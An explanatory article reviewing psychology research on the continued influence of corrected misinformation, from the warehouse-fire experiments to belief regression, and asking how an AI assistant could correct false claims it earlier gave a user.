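# Can an AI system undo false beliefs it earlier instilled in users?

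## What it means to undo a false belief

People often keep relying on a claim after learning that it is false. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect and have studied it since the 1980s, mostly by giving volunteers invented news reports and then correcting the reports. When an AI assistant misinforms a user in conversation, the same assistant often makes the correction, and it may have stored the error in the meantime.

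Suppose a tenant asks an assistant why the dishwasher leaks, and the assistant answers that the door seal has worn out. The tenant orders a new seal, cancels the plumber and tells the landlord. Two days later the tenant mentions that the water collects behind the machine, and the assistant replies that its first answer was wrong, that the seal is fine, and that the drain hose has come loose. The tenant accepts this.

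### What there is to repair

The tenant's stated belief is the easiest thing to check. When asked whether the seal is worn, the tenant now says no. But while the tenant believed it was worn, they may have inferred other things, for instance that the machine is old or that the landlord neglects the kitchen. The assistant never stated these inferences, so its correction does not mention them, and the tenant may never work out which of their opinions depended on the false belief.

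Memory can change too. A tenant who inspected the seal after the first answer might later remember seeing a crack in it. Greene and Murphy (2023), in *Debriefing works*, distinguish remembering an event from believing that it happened. They discuss "nonbelieved memories", such as an adult's memory of watching Santa Claus come down the chimney, and expect them to affect behaviour less than beliefs do. Memory and belief can also respond differently to a correction. In *Creating Non-Believed Memories for Recent Autobiographical Events*, researchers used doctored video clips to persuade people that they had done things they had not done. Telling them the truth appeared to undo the false belief, but the results for memory were partly different.

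It is less obvious what it would mean to repair trust in the assistant. If the tenant trusted the assistant too much before the error, a lower level of trust is an improvement, and restoring the old level would do harm. Trust also affects how well the correction works. Ecker, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2022), in their review *The Psychological Drivers of Misinformation Belief and its Resistance to Correction*, note that the credibility of a correction's source matters, and that it can be rational to discount a correction from a source with low credibility. This makes self-correction awkward, because when the assistant admits it was wrong about the dishwasher, it also gives the tenant evidence that it is unreliable about dishwashers.

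Decisions already made because of a false belief may also have effects that can't be reversed. The tenant can rebook the plumber and perhaps return the seal, but the floor has been exposed to water for two more days. The false claim can also affect decisions made after it is corrected. Ecker and colleagues cite experiments in which a corrected claim still affected how much people would pay for a product, or how readily they would promote a social media post.

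Correcting the tenant's belief doesn't remove copies of the error elsewhere. The landlord still has a message about a seal. The first answer is still in the chat and in the model's context, which is the text a model can see when it writes a reply. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, compares context to working memory in *Context windows*. If the chat grows very long, the application may replace earlier turns with a summary. Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost* warns that this can drop details, so the correction could be lost.

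The assistant may also have saved a note, which is text that it stores about a user or task and rereads in later conversations. Here the note might be "dishwasher has worn door seal, replacement ordered". According to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, Claude now adds to its memory during a chat instead of summarising the chat afterwards, so a note can easily predate the correction. Deleting the chat may not remove the note. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* explains that ChatGPT keeps saved memories separately from chats, so a user who wants the information gone has to delete both, along with any other source that contains it. The "Don't mention this again" option makes ChatGPT mention the information less but does not delete its source. Still, a user can delete a note outright, whereas nobody can delete a person's memory or inference.

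### Ways of taking it back

A correction is any message meant to undo a false claim. The simplest kind is a retraction, which says only that the claim was false, as in "it isn't the seal". A fuller correction may give evidence or an alternative explanation, meaning a true account of what the false claim was supposed to explain. The loose hose is an alternative explanation because it accounts for the puddle. Ecker and colleagues call detailed corrections "refutations" and report that they generally work better than plain retractions. One reason is that a tenant who hears only that the seal is fine still doesn't know what caused the puddle.

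Debriefing means telling people afterwards that they were misled, and sometimes how. It is a usual last step in studies that show volunteers something false, because experimenters owe them the truth before they leave. Clayton, Porter and colleagues (2024), in *Improving debriefing practices for participants in social science experiments*, note that ethics boards in the United States require debriefing statements, and that researchers may assume these statements "undo" the exposure. For the tenant, the equivalent would be a later message from the assistant's maker saying that the assistant had been giving bad repair advice that week.

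A company rolls back a system by replacing the deployed model, or the model's instructions, with an earlier version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in 2025. This may keep the system from telling the next tenant the same story about the seal, but it doesn't notify this tenant or change the chat, the saved note or the landlord's message.

### The residual share

To say how much of the damage to a belief is left, it helps to have a number. The residual share is the fraction of the belief change caused by a falsehood that is still there after correction:

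$$\text{residual share} = \frac{\text{belief after correction} - \text{baseline}}{\text{belief after the falsehood} - \text{baseline}}$$

In an invented example, the tenant puts the chance of a worn seal at 40 out of 100 before asking the assistant, 60 after the assistant blames the seal, and 48 after the correction. The falsehood added 20 points and 8 of them remain, so the residual share is 8/20, or 40%.

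A share of zero would mean that the tenant is back at 40, which is still too high because the seal is fine. A correction with good evidence should push the tenant's answer well below 40, which makes the share negative. For example, a final answer of 30 gives −10/20, or −50%.

The residual share is also unreliable when the falsehood shifted the belief only slightly. If it had moved the tenant from 40 to 42, one point of noise in the final answer would change the share by 50 percentage points. Averaging the share over many people can hide very different outcomes. A residual share of 40% across a hundred tenants could mean that each kept 8 points out of 20, or that forty kept all 20 and sixty kept none.

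### Compared with whom?

Using the tenant's own earlier answer as the baseline makes the strong assumption that nothing else would have changed it. The tenant may have since read a forum about leaking dishwashers, or thought harder about seals because someone kept asking about them. Experimenters can avoid this assumption by putting the same question, at the same time, to a separate group who never heard the falsehood. They could also use a group who heard only the correction, "it isn't the seal", without ever being told that it was.

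The choice can change the answer a lot, even though the tenants who were misled and then corrected end up at 48 in every row below. All the figures are invented.

| Baseline | Baseline belief | After the falsehood | After correction | Residual share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same people, beforehand | 40 | 60 | 48 | 8/20 = 40% |
| People who never heard the falsehood | 44 | 60 | 48 | 4/16 = 25% |
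| People who heard only the correction, if it leaves them at 46 | 46 | 60 | 48 | 2/14 = 14% |
| People who heard only the correction, if it leaves them at 20 | 20 | 60 | 48 | 28/40 = 70% |

The correction-only group needs two rows because its result could plausibly fall on either side of the never-misled group's. A correction has to mention the claim, and the mention alone might make people suspect a bad seal. If the correction-only group ends up at 46, then just hearing about the seal accounts for half of the 4-point gap between the corrected tenants and the never-misled group. If the correction lowers the group to 20 instead, it is a persuasive message, and the tenants who heard the falsehood first have absorbed much less of it.

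Experiments have given mixed results on whether a correction can spread a false claim to people who had not heard it. Connor Desai and Reimers (2018), in *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures*, found that people who had heard only the correction used the false claim in their reasoning about as often as people who had heard the claim and then its correction. Ecker, Lewandowsky and Chadwick (2020), in *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?*, cite an earlier experiment in which people who had received only a correction believed the false claim less than people who had heard nothing. In their own first experiment, reasoning that fitted the false claim rose slightly a week after people had seen only the correction, but this did not recur in a larger second experiment.

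The never-misled group is the fair comparison for judging repair, because the tenant would have heard no correction if the assistant had been right about the dishwasher. The correction-only group helps show how much of what remains is due to having believed the claim first.

The number for "after the falsehood" must also be chosen carefully, because false beliefs can fade without correction. If the uncorrected tenants have drifted from 60 down to 54 by the time of the last question, the second row becomes 4/10, and the share is back at 40%. Measuring this drift requires a group that nobody corrects, and researchers are not always willing to have one. Greene and Murphy, who ran a study on false COVID-19 stories in 2020, did not want anyone to leave it uncorrected, so they showed people some of the stories at the start and the rest a week later, and compared the two sets.

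Clayton and colleagues showed people misinformation about COVID-19 vaccines and compared them with a group who saw placebo content. Vaccine hesitancy was 14.3 percentage points higher than in the placebo group among people who answered before a standard debriefing, and 8.4 points higher among those who answered after it. Dividing the second figure by the first gives a residual share of about 59%. This is a loose estimate because the 5.9-point difference was not statistically significant, so the debriefing may have had no effect. In a companion study on election fraud claims, the misinformation had no detectable effect on the sample as a whole, so the residual share is not meaningful there.

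Summaries of the same research can also sound optimistic or pessimistic depending on which groups they compare. *Debunking* (Chan, Jones and colleagues, 2017) pooled 52 results and expressed them as *d*, the gap between two groups measured in standard deviations. Corrected people believed the false claim much less than people who had heard it but were not corrected (*d* = 1.14 to 1.33), but still much more than people who had never heard it (*d* = 0.75 to 1.06). Both findings are true, and researchers have argued in print about how to report them. *Reply to corrections are effective for science misinformation* (2025) defends the reporting in a later meta-analysis, which found a much smaller effect of correction (*d* = 0.39).

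### Disbelieving a claim and still using it

This arithmetic takes belief ratings at face value, but someone can rate a belief low and still act on it later. Suppose the tenant now rates the claim that the seal is worn at 5 out of 100. A month later, the landlord asks what the kitchen needs before the next tenancy, and the tenant's list includes new seals. Both answers are honest. The tenant remembered the correction when the rating question mentioned the seal, but with no such reminder in the landlord's question, remembered only that there was some trouble with a seal.

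A false belief can persist after a correction because the correction does not overwrite the claim. Ecker and colleagues describe the two as coexisting in memory and competing. One explanation is that the claim comes to mind automatically, while the correction takes effort to recall. Another is that the person never fully revised their understanding of the event. *The continued influence effect and situation models* (Hey, Schaper and Bayen, 2026) found support for the second explanation but does not treat the two as exclusive.

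*Does truth matter to voters?* describes a study in which volunteers read that police suspected Aboriginal Australians of a robbery, and then that police no longer did. When asked why the shop owner had trouble understanding the robbers, some volunteers answered that the robbers were speaking an Aboriginal language, though this was not in the report. Yet most of the volunteers could recall the correction when asked about it directly.

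For this reason many experiments use both direct ratings and inference questions, which bear on the claim without stating it, and the two can give different results. In the first experiment by Ecker, Lewandowsky and Chadwick, correcting a false claim that people had already seen lowered their belief in it a week later from 4.81 to 3.86 on a ten-point scale. Scores on the inference questions fell only from 5.31 to 5.04, a drop too small to distinguish from chance. Their larger second experiment found a reduction on both measures, and *Correction format has a limited role when debunking misinformation* notes that various studies have found corrections about equally effective whichever measure they used. Still, a low belief rating cannot rule out that the claim continues to affect a person's reasoning, and a user's "ok, thanks" after a correction is even weaker evidence than a rating.

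## The warehouse fire: why people keep using a retracted claim

Much of what psychologists know about the continued influence effect comes from an invented story about a fire in a stationery warehouse. Wilkes and Leatherbarrow introduced it in 1988, and researchers have adapted it since. In *Correcting Causal Explanations in Memory*, Johnson and Seifert (1993) printed the messages they gave to students at the University of Michigan.

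### The story and the questions

People read the basic story as thirteen short messages, one at a time. On a January evening an alarm call comes in from the warehouse, and the fire in its storage hall is soon out of control. A security guard had smelled smoke. At 4 a.m. the fire captain suggests that a short circuit in the wiring of a closet started the fire. The false claim comes half an hour later, when a police investigator named Lucas passes on reports that the closet contained cans of oil paint and pressurised gas cylinders.

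The next three messages report thick, oily smoke and intense heat, then explosions, then two firefighters in hospital after breathing toxic fumes. Paint and gas would explain all of these. Nobody in the story connects them to the closet, but a reader easily can. Two more messages mention a small fire six months earlier and the owner's insurance. Lucas then retracts the claim in a second message, saying that the closet was empty before the fire. Finally, a supervisor lists the paper, envelopes and photocopiers in the storage hall, and the captain reports that the fire is out.

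After ten minutes on an unrelated task, the students answered factual questions about the story and then inference questions, such as what could have caused the explosions or the toxic fumes. The last questions checked whether they had noticed a correction. A coder who did not know which version each student had read counted the answers that relied on paint, gas or careless storage.

Other students read different booklets for comparison. In one version, Lucas's second message reports only that the firefighters have left hospital, so the claim is never retracted. In another, Lucas reports from the start that the closet was empty, so the reader is never told that it held paint or gas.

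In Wilkes and Leatherbarrow's 1988 study, about 30% of participants kept relying on the claim after it was retracted, and 97% of those people could correctly recall the retraction (summarised in Kan, Pizzonia and colleagues, 2021, *Exploring factors that mitigate the continued influence of misinformation*).

### What the retraction achieved

In their second experiment, Johnson and Seifert added a message saying that firefighters had found petrol-soaked rags and suspicious steel drums in the storage hall, which made arson an alternative explanation for the fire. The 81 students were in four groups, and the table gives each group's average counts.

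| What the students read | Answers pointing to paint and gas | Direct mentions of paint or gas |
|---|---|---|
| Paint and gas in the closet, no retraction | 4.32 | 3.47 |
| Paint and gas, then the retraction | 4.14 | 3.71 |
| Paint and gas, then the retraction and signs of arson | 2.60 | 3.25 |
| Signs of arson, with no mention of paint or gas | 2.10 | 0.29 |

The retraction alone had almost no effect, although 95% of the students who read it could recall it. Adding the signs of arson brought the count close to that of students who had never heard about the paint. Only 75% of the students in the arson group recalled the retraction, so better recall can't explain why they relied on the claim less.

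Calculated from these counts instead of from belief ratings, the residual share is about 92% for the bare retraction and 23% for the retraction with arson. The 23% is probably too low, because the uncorrected students had read nothing about arson, and the petrol-soaked rags might have drawn some answers away from the paint even without a retraction. The experiment lacked a group that read about the paint and the arson but never saw the claim withdrawn. If such a group had averaged 3.0, the residual share would be 0.5/0.9, or 56%.

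Students who read about arson still directly mentioned paint or gas nearly as often as students who had read no retraction. This suggests that the claim remained available in memory despite the alternative explanation, although the count includes the students' written summaries of the story, where mentioning the paint is a weaker sign of relying on it.

Bare retractions have sometimes worked better. Bush, Johnson and Seifert (1994), in *The Implications of Corrections*, ran the fire story with 116 students and found that a bare retraction cut the count from 4.05 to 2.16, compared with 0.70 among students who had never heard the claim. About 44% of the claim's effect therefore remained. The wording may have helped, since this retraction denied outright that there had been paint or gas in the closet, while the 1993 version put the denial in a subordinate clause. With about twenty students in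 each group, chance may also explain some of the difference.

The effect is well established. The best-known version of the experiment, by Johnson and Seifert (1994), found a gap of *d* = 1.52 between readers who received a correction and readers who never saw the claim. Laurent, Kosinski and Rusinek (2023), in *I know It's false, but I keep thinking as if it were true*, closely repeated that experiment with 44 French speakers and confirmed the result. But the original gap was unusually large, well above the pooled estimates for the same comparison in the meta-analysis *Debunking*.

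### Why the claim survives

One explanation is that people build a mental model of the event as they read, and in that model the paint and gas cylinders connect the closet to the smoke, explosions and fumes. The retraction removes the cause but leaves its apparent effects in place. When readers then have to say what exploded, the gas cylinders are the only candidate. Buczel, Szyszka and colleagues (2022), in *Vaccination against misinformation*, describe this as a preference for a coherent but inaccurate model over an accurate one with a gap in it.

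Johnson and Seifert's first experiment in 1993 supports this. Some students read a version of the story in which the paint and gas were in a shop across the street. Of these students, 80% could later recall what the shop sold, but the group averaged only 1.13 answers pointing to flammable materials, compared with 3.40 for students who had read about paint in the closet and then the retraction. So the story has to place the materials where they could have fed the fire, and it isn't enough just to mention them.

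A reader may also accept the retraction without working through what follows from it. The reader now believes the closet was empty, but still believes that the fumes came from paint and that the owner was careless. Buczel and colleagues describe this as a local update, whereas people draw conclusions from their whole model of the event. But leftover conclusions can't explain all of the claim's continued influence. Johnson and Seifert (1992), in *Memory and Discredited Information*, found that the claim influenced readers just as much when the retraction was the very next message, before there were any explosions or fumes to explain. Those readers probably went back to the claim after learning that it was false.

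Researchers usually treat the gap and the failure to integrate the retraction as parts of a single theory, the model-updating account. According to its main rival, the retrieval account, the error occurs later, when a question brings the claim to mind more easily than the retraction. In one version of this account, people first store a claim as true and then attach a "false" tag to it, and they can later retrieve the claim without the tag. The retrieval account is consistent with the finding that almost everyone can recall the retraction when asked about it, because a question about corrections directly prompts people to retrieve the tag.

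The two accounts suggest different remedies. If people keep using a retracted claim because their mental model of the event depends on it, a correction should give them another explanation to put in its place. If they recall the claim without the correction, they need a reminder when they are about to use it again, which may be long after the conversation in which they accepted the correction.

### A test of the two accounts

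Hey and colleagues tried to separate the accounts with a story about a waterworks that shuts its river intake because of dead fish. A man blames a pharmaceutical company for dumping toxic waste. Later, another man reports that there is no evidence against the company and that its factory met all standards. Each man was either a journalist who had reported something accurately or a blogger who had misled people. The researchers varied the two men's descriptions independently across 435 UK participants.

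They also varied when participants learned who each man was. Half learned this just before reading his statement. The other half learned it after reading the statement and answering nine questions about their understanding of events. Everyone then spent 45 minutes on other tasks before rating several claims, including one that the company should take responsibility.

By the time they rated the claim, all the participants had been told how credible the accuser and the retractor were. If people judge a claim when they retrieve it, these reputations should have affected the ratings in both halves of the group. They affected only the ratings of participants who had known them while reading. Among those participants, a credible accuser raised agreement with the claim, and a credible retractor lowered it by about the same amount. Among participants who learned the reputations after reading, neither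 had a detectable effect, and the data favoured "no effect" over "some effect" by about six to one for the accuser and five to one for the retractor.

The researchers used the nine questions to measure each person's mental model. People whose answers after the retraction still relied more on the dumping tended to agree more with the claim 45 minutes later (a correlation of 0.57). This is good evidence that part of the continued influence effect arises while people are taking in the story.

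The evidence against the retrieval account is weaker. The people who learned about the sources late may have forgotten which man was the blogger, which Hey and colleagues consider unlikely but do not rule out. Some results also fit the model-updating account poorly. Among people who knew the sources early, the retractor's reputation affected the final ratings beyond its effect on the model. Their model from before the retraction also predicted the final ratings about as well as their model from after it. Hey and colleagues infer that the retraction created a new version of the model while the old one stayed accessible. This is close to the retrieval account, in which two memories compete.

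All the participants read both the accusation and its retraction. The experiment can therefore explain why some agreed with the accusation more than others did, but not how much of their agreement the accusation caused.

### Offering another cause

The model-updating account predicts that an alternative explanation will help, and it usually does. According to Kan and colleagues, both *Debunking* and a 2020 meta-analysis by Walter and Tukachinsky support this. Kan and colleagues add that an alternative explanation usually does not remove the effect altogether, although it appeared to in one of Johnson and Seifert's experiments.

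Their own experiments show that a correction's effect depends heavily on its wording. In one, 248 students read about a minibus accident in which the passengers were supposedly elderly. They then answered six open questions, and the researchers counted how many answers relied on the passengers being old. Students who read no correction averaged about 2.7 such answers, and those who read a vague correction, which neither named the false claim nor replaced it, averaged 2.78. When the correction named the claim but offered no replacement, the average fell to 0.81. When the correction said that the passengers were schoolchildren coming home from a field trip, the average was about 0.2, whether or not it also named the false claim.

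When asked directly about the passengers' age, 96% of the students who had read the vague correction still chose "elderly", compared with 7% of those who had read a correction that named the claim and gave the alternative.

Even with an average as low as 0.2, the researchers could not conclude that the effect had gone. The average did not differ significantly from that of students who had never heard the claim, but a further test could not establish that the two were equivalent. In a second experiment, which used a false report that burglars had stolen a minivan, the researchers could conclude that the effect had gone when the correction both named the claim and gave an alternative.

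The alternative may have worked so well in the minibus story because it rules out the original claim. If the passengers were schoolchildren, they weren't elderly. In the warehouse story, the fire could have been arson even if the warehouse was full of paint.

Suppose a chatbot has wrongly told a user that their electricity bill doubled because the supplier raised its prices. A bare retraction would be "I was wrong about your supplier. It didn't raise its prices." A correction with an alternative explanation would be "Your supplier didn't raise its prices. The bill doubled because it covers two months instead of one." This correction identifies the false claim and explains why the bill doubled. "Sorry, there was a mistake in my last answer" does neither, much like the vague correction in the minibus experiment.

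The assistant may not know why the bill doubled. Buczel and colleagues point out that a credible alternative explanation is often impossible to find outside the laboratory. A language model can produce a plausible one anyway, and if it is wrong, the user has exchanged one false belief for another. When the assistant doesn't know the cause, it would be better to name the false claim and suggest that the user check the dates on the bill. Naming the false claim helped considerably in the minibus experiment, even without an alternative.

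### Warnings, origins and sources

Researchers have also tried warning people before they encounter a false claim. In *Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation* (2010), a specific warning that explained the continued influence effect in detail made people rely less on the retracted information, though they still relied on it somewhat. According to Buczel and colleagues, combining a warning with an alternative explanation works better than either alone. They also doubt that anyone can realistically warn people before they encounter a particular falsehood. An assistant's maker could show every user a general warning, but the warning that helped in the 2010 study was much more detailed than a line under the chat box saying that the assistant can make mistakes.

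Inoculation adds practice to the warning by showing people misleading arguments together with their rebuttals, so they have counterarguments ready when they meet similar arguments later. Buczel and colleagues inoculated half their participants and varied the source of the retractions. When the source was both expert and trustworthy, inoculated people believed the retractions more and relied less on the false claims. The source made no difference to people who weren't inoculated. Inoculation may therefore have worked partly by making people pay attention to who was correcting them. If so, it would help an assistant's users only if they still found the assistant credible.

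The same researchers cite a study in which inoculation worked better after people encountered the falsehood than before. That timing suits an assistant, because nobody knows in advance which errors it will make.

Explaining where a falsehood came from should help if people are puzzled that anyone made the claim. In ordinary conversation, listeners assume that what speakers say is relevant and that they have good reason to say it. Readers who learn that the closet was empty may therefore wonder why Lucas reported paint and gas. Bush and colleagues suspected that readers resolve this by assuming the first report must have had some truth in it. Some of their students did compromise in this way, saying, for example, that the gas had been "put back" in the closet before the fire.

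Two of their corrections therefore explained the mistake. In one, a truckers' strike had stopped an expected delivery of paint and gas. In the other, the closet had contained cans of coffee and soda. Students who read these averaged 1.74 and 1.85 answers pointing to paint and gas, compared with 2.16 after the bare retraction. Students who were told more emphatically that no paint or gas had ever been stored anywhere on the premises averaged 3.16. Bush and colleagues suggest that readers took the insistence as a sign of doubt.

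These results are weaker than they look. The statistical test that favoured explanations compared them with the bare and emphatic retractions combined, and most of the difference came from the emphatic retraction. An explanation improved on the bare retraction by less than half an answer. The apparent harm from emphasis could also be due to chance (*p* = .10).

A later and larger study, Connor Desai and Reimers's *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness of a given correction?* (2022), found no benefit from explaining why the false report was made. It presented the fire story as a series of tweets to 365 Americans. Some read a plain correction, while others read one that also called the false report an honest error or a deliberate lie. All three corrections cut references to the paint and gas to roughly a third of the uncorrected level, and neither explanation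 detectably improved on the plain correction. A second experiment gave the same result.

In the electricity bill example, then, adding "I confused your supplier with another company" might satisfy the user's curiosity, but there is little reason to expect it to reduce the false belief more than a clear correction alone would. Connor Desai and Reimers suggest that an explanation might even draw attention back to the claim or make people wonder what else is wrong.

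Discrediting the source of a claim after people have absorbed it tends to work poorly too. Calling the report a lie did not help in the fire experiments. Connor Desai and Reimers also describe a study by Green and Donahue in which readers learned that a report was either made up or wrong because of a mix-up. They thought worse of the author if the report was made up, but it influenced their beliefs about the story just as much in both cases.

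Results from the late group in Hey and colleagues' experiment support the same conclusion. Before learning anything about the accuser, these people accepted his accusation about as readily as people who knew that it came from a credible journalist. They learned that he was an unreliable blogger after answering questions about the accusation but before reading the retraction. They went on agreeing with the accusation as much as people who learned that he was a good journalist.

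However, Connor Desai and Reimers cite research in which people were less influenced by inadmissible evidence when they had reason to suspect the motives behind it, even when the suspicion arose afterwards. On balance, telling users that an assistant was unreliable last month still seems a poor substitute for telling them which of its claims were false.

### Stories and people

The fire story may make corrections look less effective than they often are. In their second experiment, Connor Desai and Reimers compared it with a story about a van crash, in which the false claim was that the driver had been drinking. They matched the two stories in structure and in the length and position of the key messages. Among people who read a correction, between 50% and 81% of those given the fire story recalled the correction and still used the claim at least once, compared with 18% to 25% of those given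 the van crash story. The groups had only about twenty people each, but the gap is large, and the researchers could not explain it.

False claims about someone's character seem even easier to withdraw, at least sometimes. Mickelberg, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Did he or didn't he?*, asked people to form an impression of a fictitious man called John from 27 statements about his behaviour. Most were neutral, but one was damning, for example that he had had an affair with his best friend's wife. Some participants later read a retraction of it. In one of three experiments with different accusations, the retracted accusation still lowered people's opinion of John. In the other two, people discounted it completely.

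This fits the idea that a claim persists because it explains something. John's affair doesn't explain why he sings in the car, so a reader can drop it without leaving much unexplained. Mickelberg and colleagues tried to tie the accusation to the rest of the story by adding that John and his wife had seen a marriage therapist, but such additions had no consistent effect across the three experiments.

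Earlier studies that did find a lasting effect on impressions often used claims that matched what people already thought. Mickelberg and colleagues describe one in which a politician had supposedly taken money from a convicted felon. After a correction, the allegation kept hurting the politician's image only among people who supported the other party. In another study, a mistaken psychiatric diagnosis still affected people's judgements of a patient after it was retracted. An assistant might therefore find it fairly easy to undo the effect of a false remark about a stranger, but harder if the remark confirmed something the user already suspected.

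## News headlines: the timing of corrections and the effect of repetition

In the fire experiments, people usually read the claim, its retraction and the test questions in one sitting. Headlines make it easier to study longer periods. A researcher can correct a headline with one word, include dozens in an experiment, and invite people back a week or a month later to see what they still believe.

### Before, during or after the claim

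*Timing matters when correcting fake news* (Brashier, Pennycook and colleagues, 2021) reports two nearly identical experiments with 2,683 people in total. Each person rated the accuracy of 36 headlines on a scale from 1 to 4. Half were true headlines from mainstream outlets, and half had been identified as fabricated by the fact-checking site Snopes. One group saw a "true" or "false" tag just before each headline, another saw it alongside the headline, and a third saw it just after reading and rating the headline. A control group saw no tags. A week later, everyone rated the same headlines again without tags.

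The table compares each group's ratings a week later with the control group's.

| Position of the tag | Headlines misjudged as true or false | Belief in false headlines (scale of 1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the headline | 6.6% more in the first experiment, 5.7% fewer in the second | 0.04 points higher, possibly by chance |
| Alongside the headline | 8.6% fewer | 0.08 points lower |
| After the headline | 25.3% fewer | 0.12 points lower |

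The 25.3% overstates how well the later tags worked against false headlines, because it also counts errors about true ones. Tags shown afterwards clearly did better than tags shown alongside only for true headlines. For false headlines, the difference could be due to chance. Even the larger reduction of 0.12 points is small, although a one-word tag gives people no reason to disbelieve the headline and they had a week to forget the tag.

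Brashier and colleagues conclude that people store both the headline and the tag, and that the tag fades from memory. Tags shown before the headline worked worst. They should have worked best if falsehoods persisted because people refuse to change their minds, since a reader who already knows that a headline is false has nothing to revise. A tag that follows a judgement acts as feedback on it, and people remember feedback well, especially when it surprises them. People who saw "false" first may also have skimmed the headline, leaving them with little to connect the tag to a week later.

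Participants in the experiment had to rate each headline before learning whether it was true, and Brashier and colleagues expect this benefit to be smaller among people who scroll without judging what they read. A user who skims a chatbot's answer may be in a similar position.

### How long the claim has stood

In these experiments, the tags shown afterwards appeared immediately after the headline. A chatbot's mistake may go unnoticed for days, so it also matters whether false beliefs become harder to correct the longer people hold them.

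Correcting a claim a few minutes sooner doesn't seem to make a difference. In 1992, Johnson and Seifert placed the retraction in the fire story either in the very next message or six messages later. Students still mentioned paint or gas 3.5 times on average after the immediate retraction and 2.7 times after the later one, not a significant difference. Students who had never heard the claim averaged 1.0 mentions. Johnson and Seifert (1994) reported the same pattern in their better-known paper.

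Rich and Zaragoza (2020), in *Correcting Misinformation in News Stories*, compared corrections that came minutes after the false information with corrections that came two days later, and found no evidence that the delay mattered.

Corrections might work less well when they come a week late. In *The effect of correction timing on the continued influence effect of misinformation*, Jia (2024) gave 86 students short stories and corrected them immediately, after a day or after a week. When the corrections offered an alternative explanation, the week-long group relied more on the false claim in their reasoning than either of the other groups. When the corrections came from an authoritative source, the week-long group relied on it more than the one-day group, but not detectably more than the immediate group. Each group had only about thirty students, and Jia acknowledges that the study lacked suitable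 control conditions. The results are a reason to test longer delays, but they are not enough to show that a week's delay makes corrections less effective.

Readers appear to start revising their understanding as soon as they reach a correction. In *Real-time processing of misinformation and its correction*, Wong, Yu and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of 74 students reading pairs of short news passages. When the second passage changed the cause given in the first, students took longer to read it, even after accounting for its length, and spent less time on details unrelated to the cause. But slower readers did not, overall, rely less on the false cause afterwards. The students read each correction soon after the claim, so the study doesn't show whether revision becomes harder after a long delay.

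The evidence gives an assistant no reason to delay a correction. Even if the correction would work just as well two days later, the user may have acted on the error by then.

### How repetition makes a claim seem true

People tend to judge a statement as more true when they have seen or heard it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. Hasher and colleagues first found it with plausible but obscure trivia statements, some true and some false. *Sustaining corrected beliefs in false news headlines over time* (Wahlheim, Kemp and colleagues, 2025) reviews later studies that found it with marketing claims and news headlines.

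One explanation is that a familiar statement is easier to process, and people mistake that ease for a sign of truth. They can overrule the feeling if they remember, for example, that the statement came from an unreliable website or that someone had shown it to be false. If they forget those details, they can judge the statement only by how familiar it feels.

In 2018, Pennycook and colleagues tested the effect of repetition using false headlines laid out like Facebook posts. Repeating the headlines made people later judge them more accurate, even when the repeated headlines were labeled false. Brashier and colleagues cite this study as evidence that a single exposure is enough to make a fake headline seem truer.

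Wahlheim and colleagues cite experiments in which directing people's attention to accuracy reduced or eliminated the effect. This suggests that a user who is checking a chatbot's answers may be less susceptible than one who is using them for another task.

### Why corrected beliefs come back

People often accept a correction and then drift back towards the false belief over the following days or weeks, which is called belief regression. In *The Role of Familiarity in Correcting Inaccurate Information*, Swire, Ecker and Lewandowsky (2017) had people rate myths and facts before correcting the myths. *Recalling fake news during real news corrections can impair or enhance memory* summarises this study as finding that beliefs returned further towards their original level after longer delays, and more so in older adults than in younger ones. Both patterns are consistent with people forgetting the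 corrections.

In *Memory failure predicts belief regression after the correction of misinformation*, Swire-Thompson, Dobbs and colleagues (2022) measured this forgetting directly. They asked 612 Americans to rate 16 false claims and 16 facts from 0 to 10. They then corrected the false claims for 410 of them, while the rest were a control group. Each correction repeated the claim, said that it was false, and gave a reputable source and a short explanation. For example, the correction to the claim that mercury in vaccines can cause harm explained that the type used in vaccines leaves the body quickly. Everyone rated the claims again immediately and a month later.

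To measure how far each person drifted back, the researchers calculated an index:

$$\text{regression index} = \frac{\text{belief a month later} - \text{belief just after correction}}{\text{belief before correction} - \text{belief just after correction}}$$

An index of 0 means the improvement lasted in full, and an index of 1 means it disappeared. Someone whose rating fell from 6 to 1 after the correction and was back at 3 a month later would have an index of 2/5, or 0.4. For a subset of eight false claims, the average was 0.49, so about half of the improvement was gone after a month. The index is not a residual share, because the participants had met these claims in ordinary life and nobody knew what they would have believed without them.

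Belief in confirmed facts also faded. For eight facts that people had initially doubted about as much as they believed the eight false claims, the index averaged 0.37, which did not differ significantly from the 0.49 for the false claims. Much of belief regression may therefore be ordinary forgetting of what the researchers said, rather than an effect specific to falsehoods.

The researchers also asked people whether they remembered being told each claim was true or false. This separates people who remember the correction but reject it from people who think the researchers confirmed the claim.

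| Share of all responses to false claims | Just after correction | A month later |
|---|---|---|
| Believed the claim | 11.7% | 27.4% |
| Believed it, remembering that the researchers had called it false | 7.0% | 6.2% |
| Believed it, thinking that the researchers had called it true | 4.1% | 15.6% |

People were no more likely to reject the corrections after a month. Most of the rise in belief came from people who misremembered what the researchers had told them, and the rest from people who were unsure. Among those who thought after a month that the researchers had called a claim true, 78% had correctly remembered it as false on the first day.

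Memory for the corrections accounted for an estimated 66% of the variation between people in the regression index, after an adjustment for measurement error. Forgetting may not have caused all of that regression, because belief can also affect reported memory. Someone who has forgotten the correction but finds the claim plausible may guess that the researchers had called it true.

In three experiments, Rich and Zaragoza found that belief in the false information rose over the two days after a correction even though people still remembered the correction, so forgetting can't explain this result either. The two studies used different materials and delays, so they don't directly contradict each other. Perhaps people can recall a correction when asked about it but don't think of it when they judge the claim, as seemed to happen with the warehouse fire.

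*Time is the fire in which message effects burn* found, in two experiments with 6,983 people in total, that the effects of fact-checks largely faded within two weeks but lasted significantly longer with simple "accuracy reminders". Swire-Thompson and colleagues also suggest repeating corrections, though they did not test this.

### Should a correction repeat the falsehood?

A correction often repeats the false claim, and repetition can make a claim seem truer (the illusory truth effect). Someone told "the seal isn't worn" may later forget the "isn't" and find the idea of a worn seal more familiar. Some psychologists argued that a correction could therefore leave people believing the false claim more than they did before, which is called a familiarity backfire effect. This concern led to the advice that a correction should state the truth without mentioning the myth.

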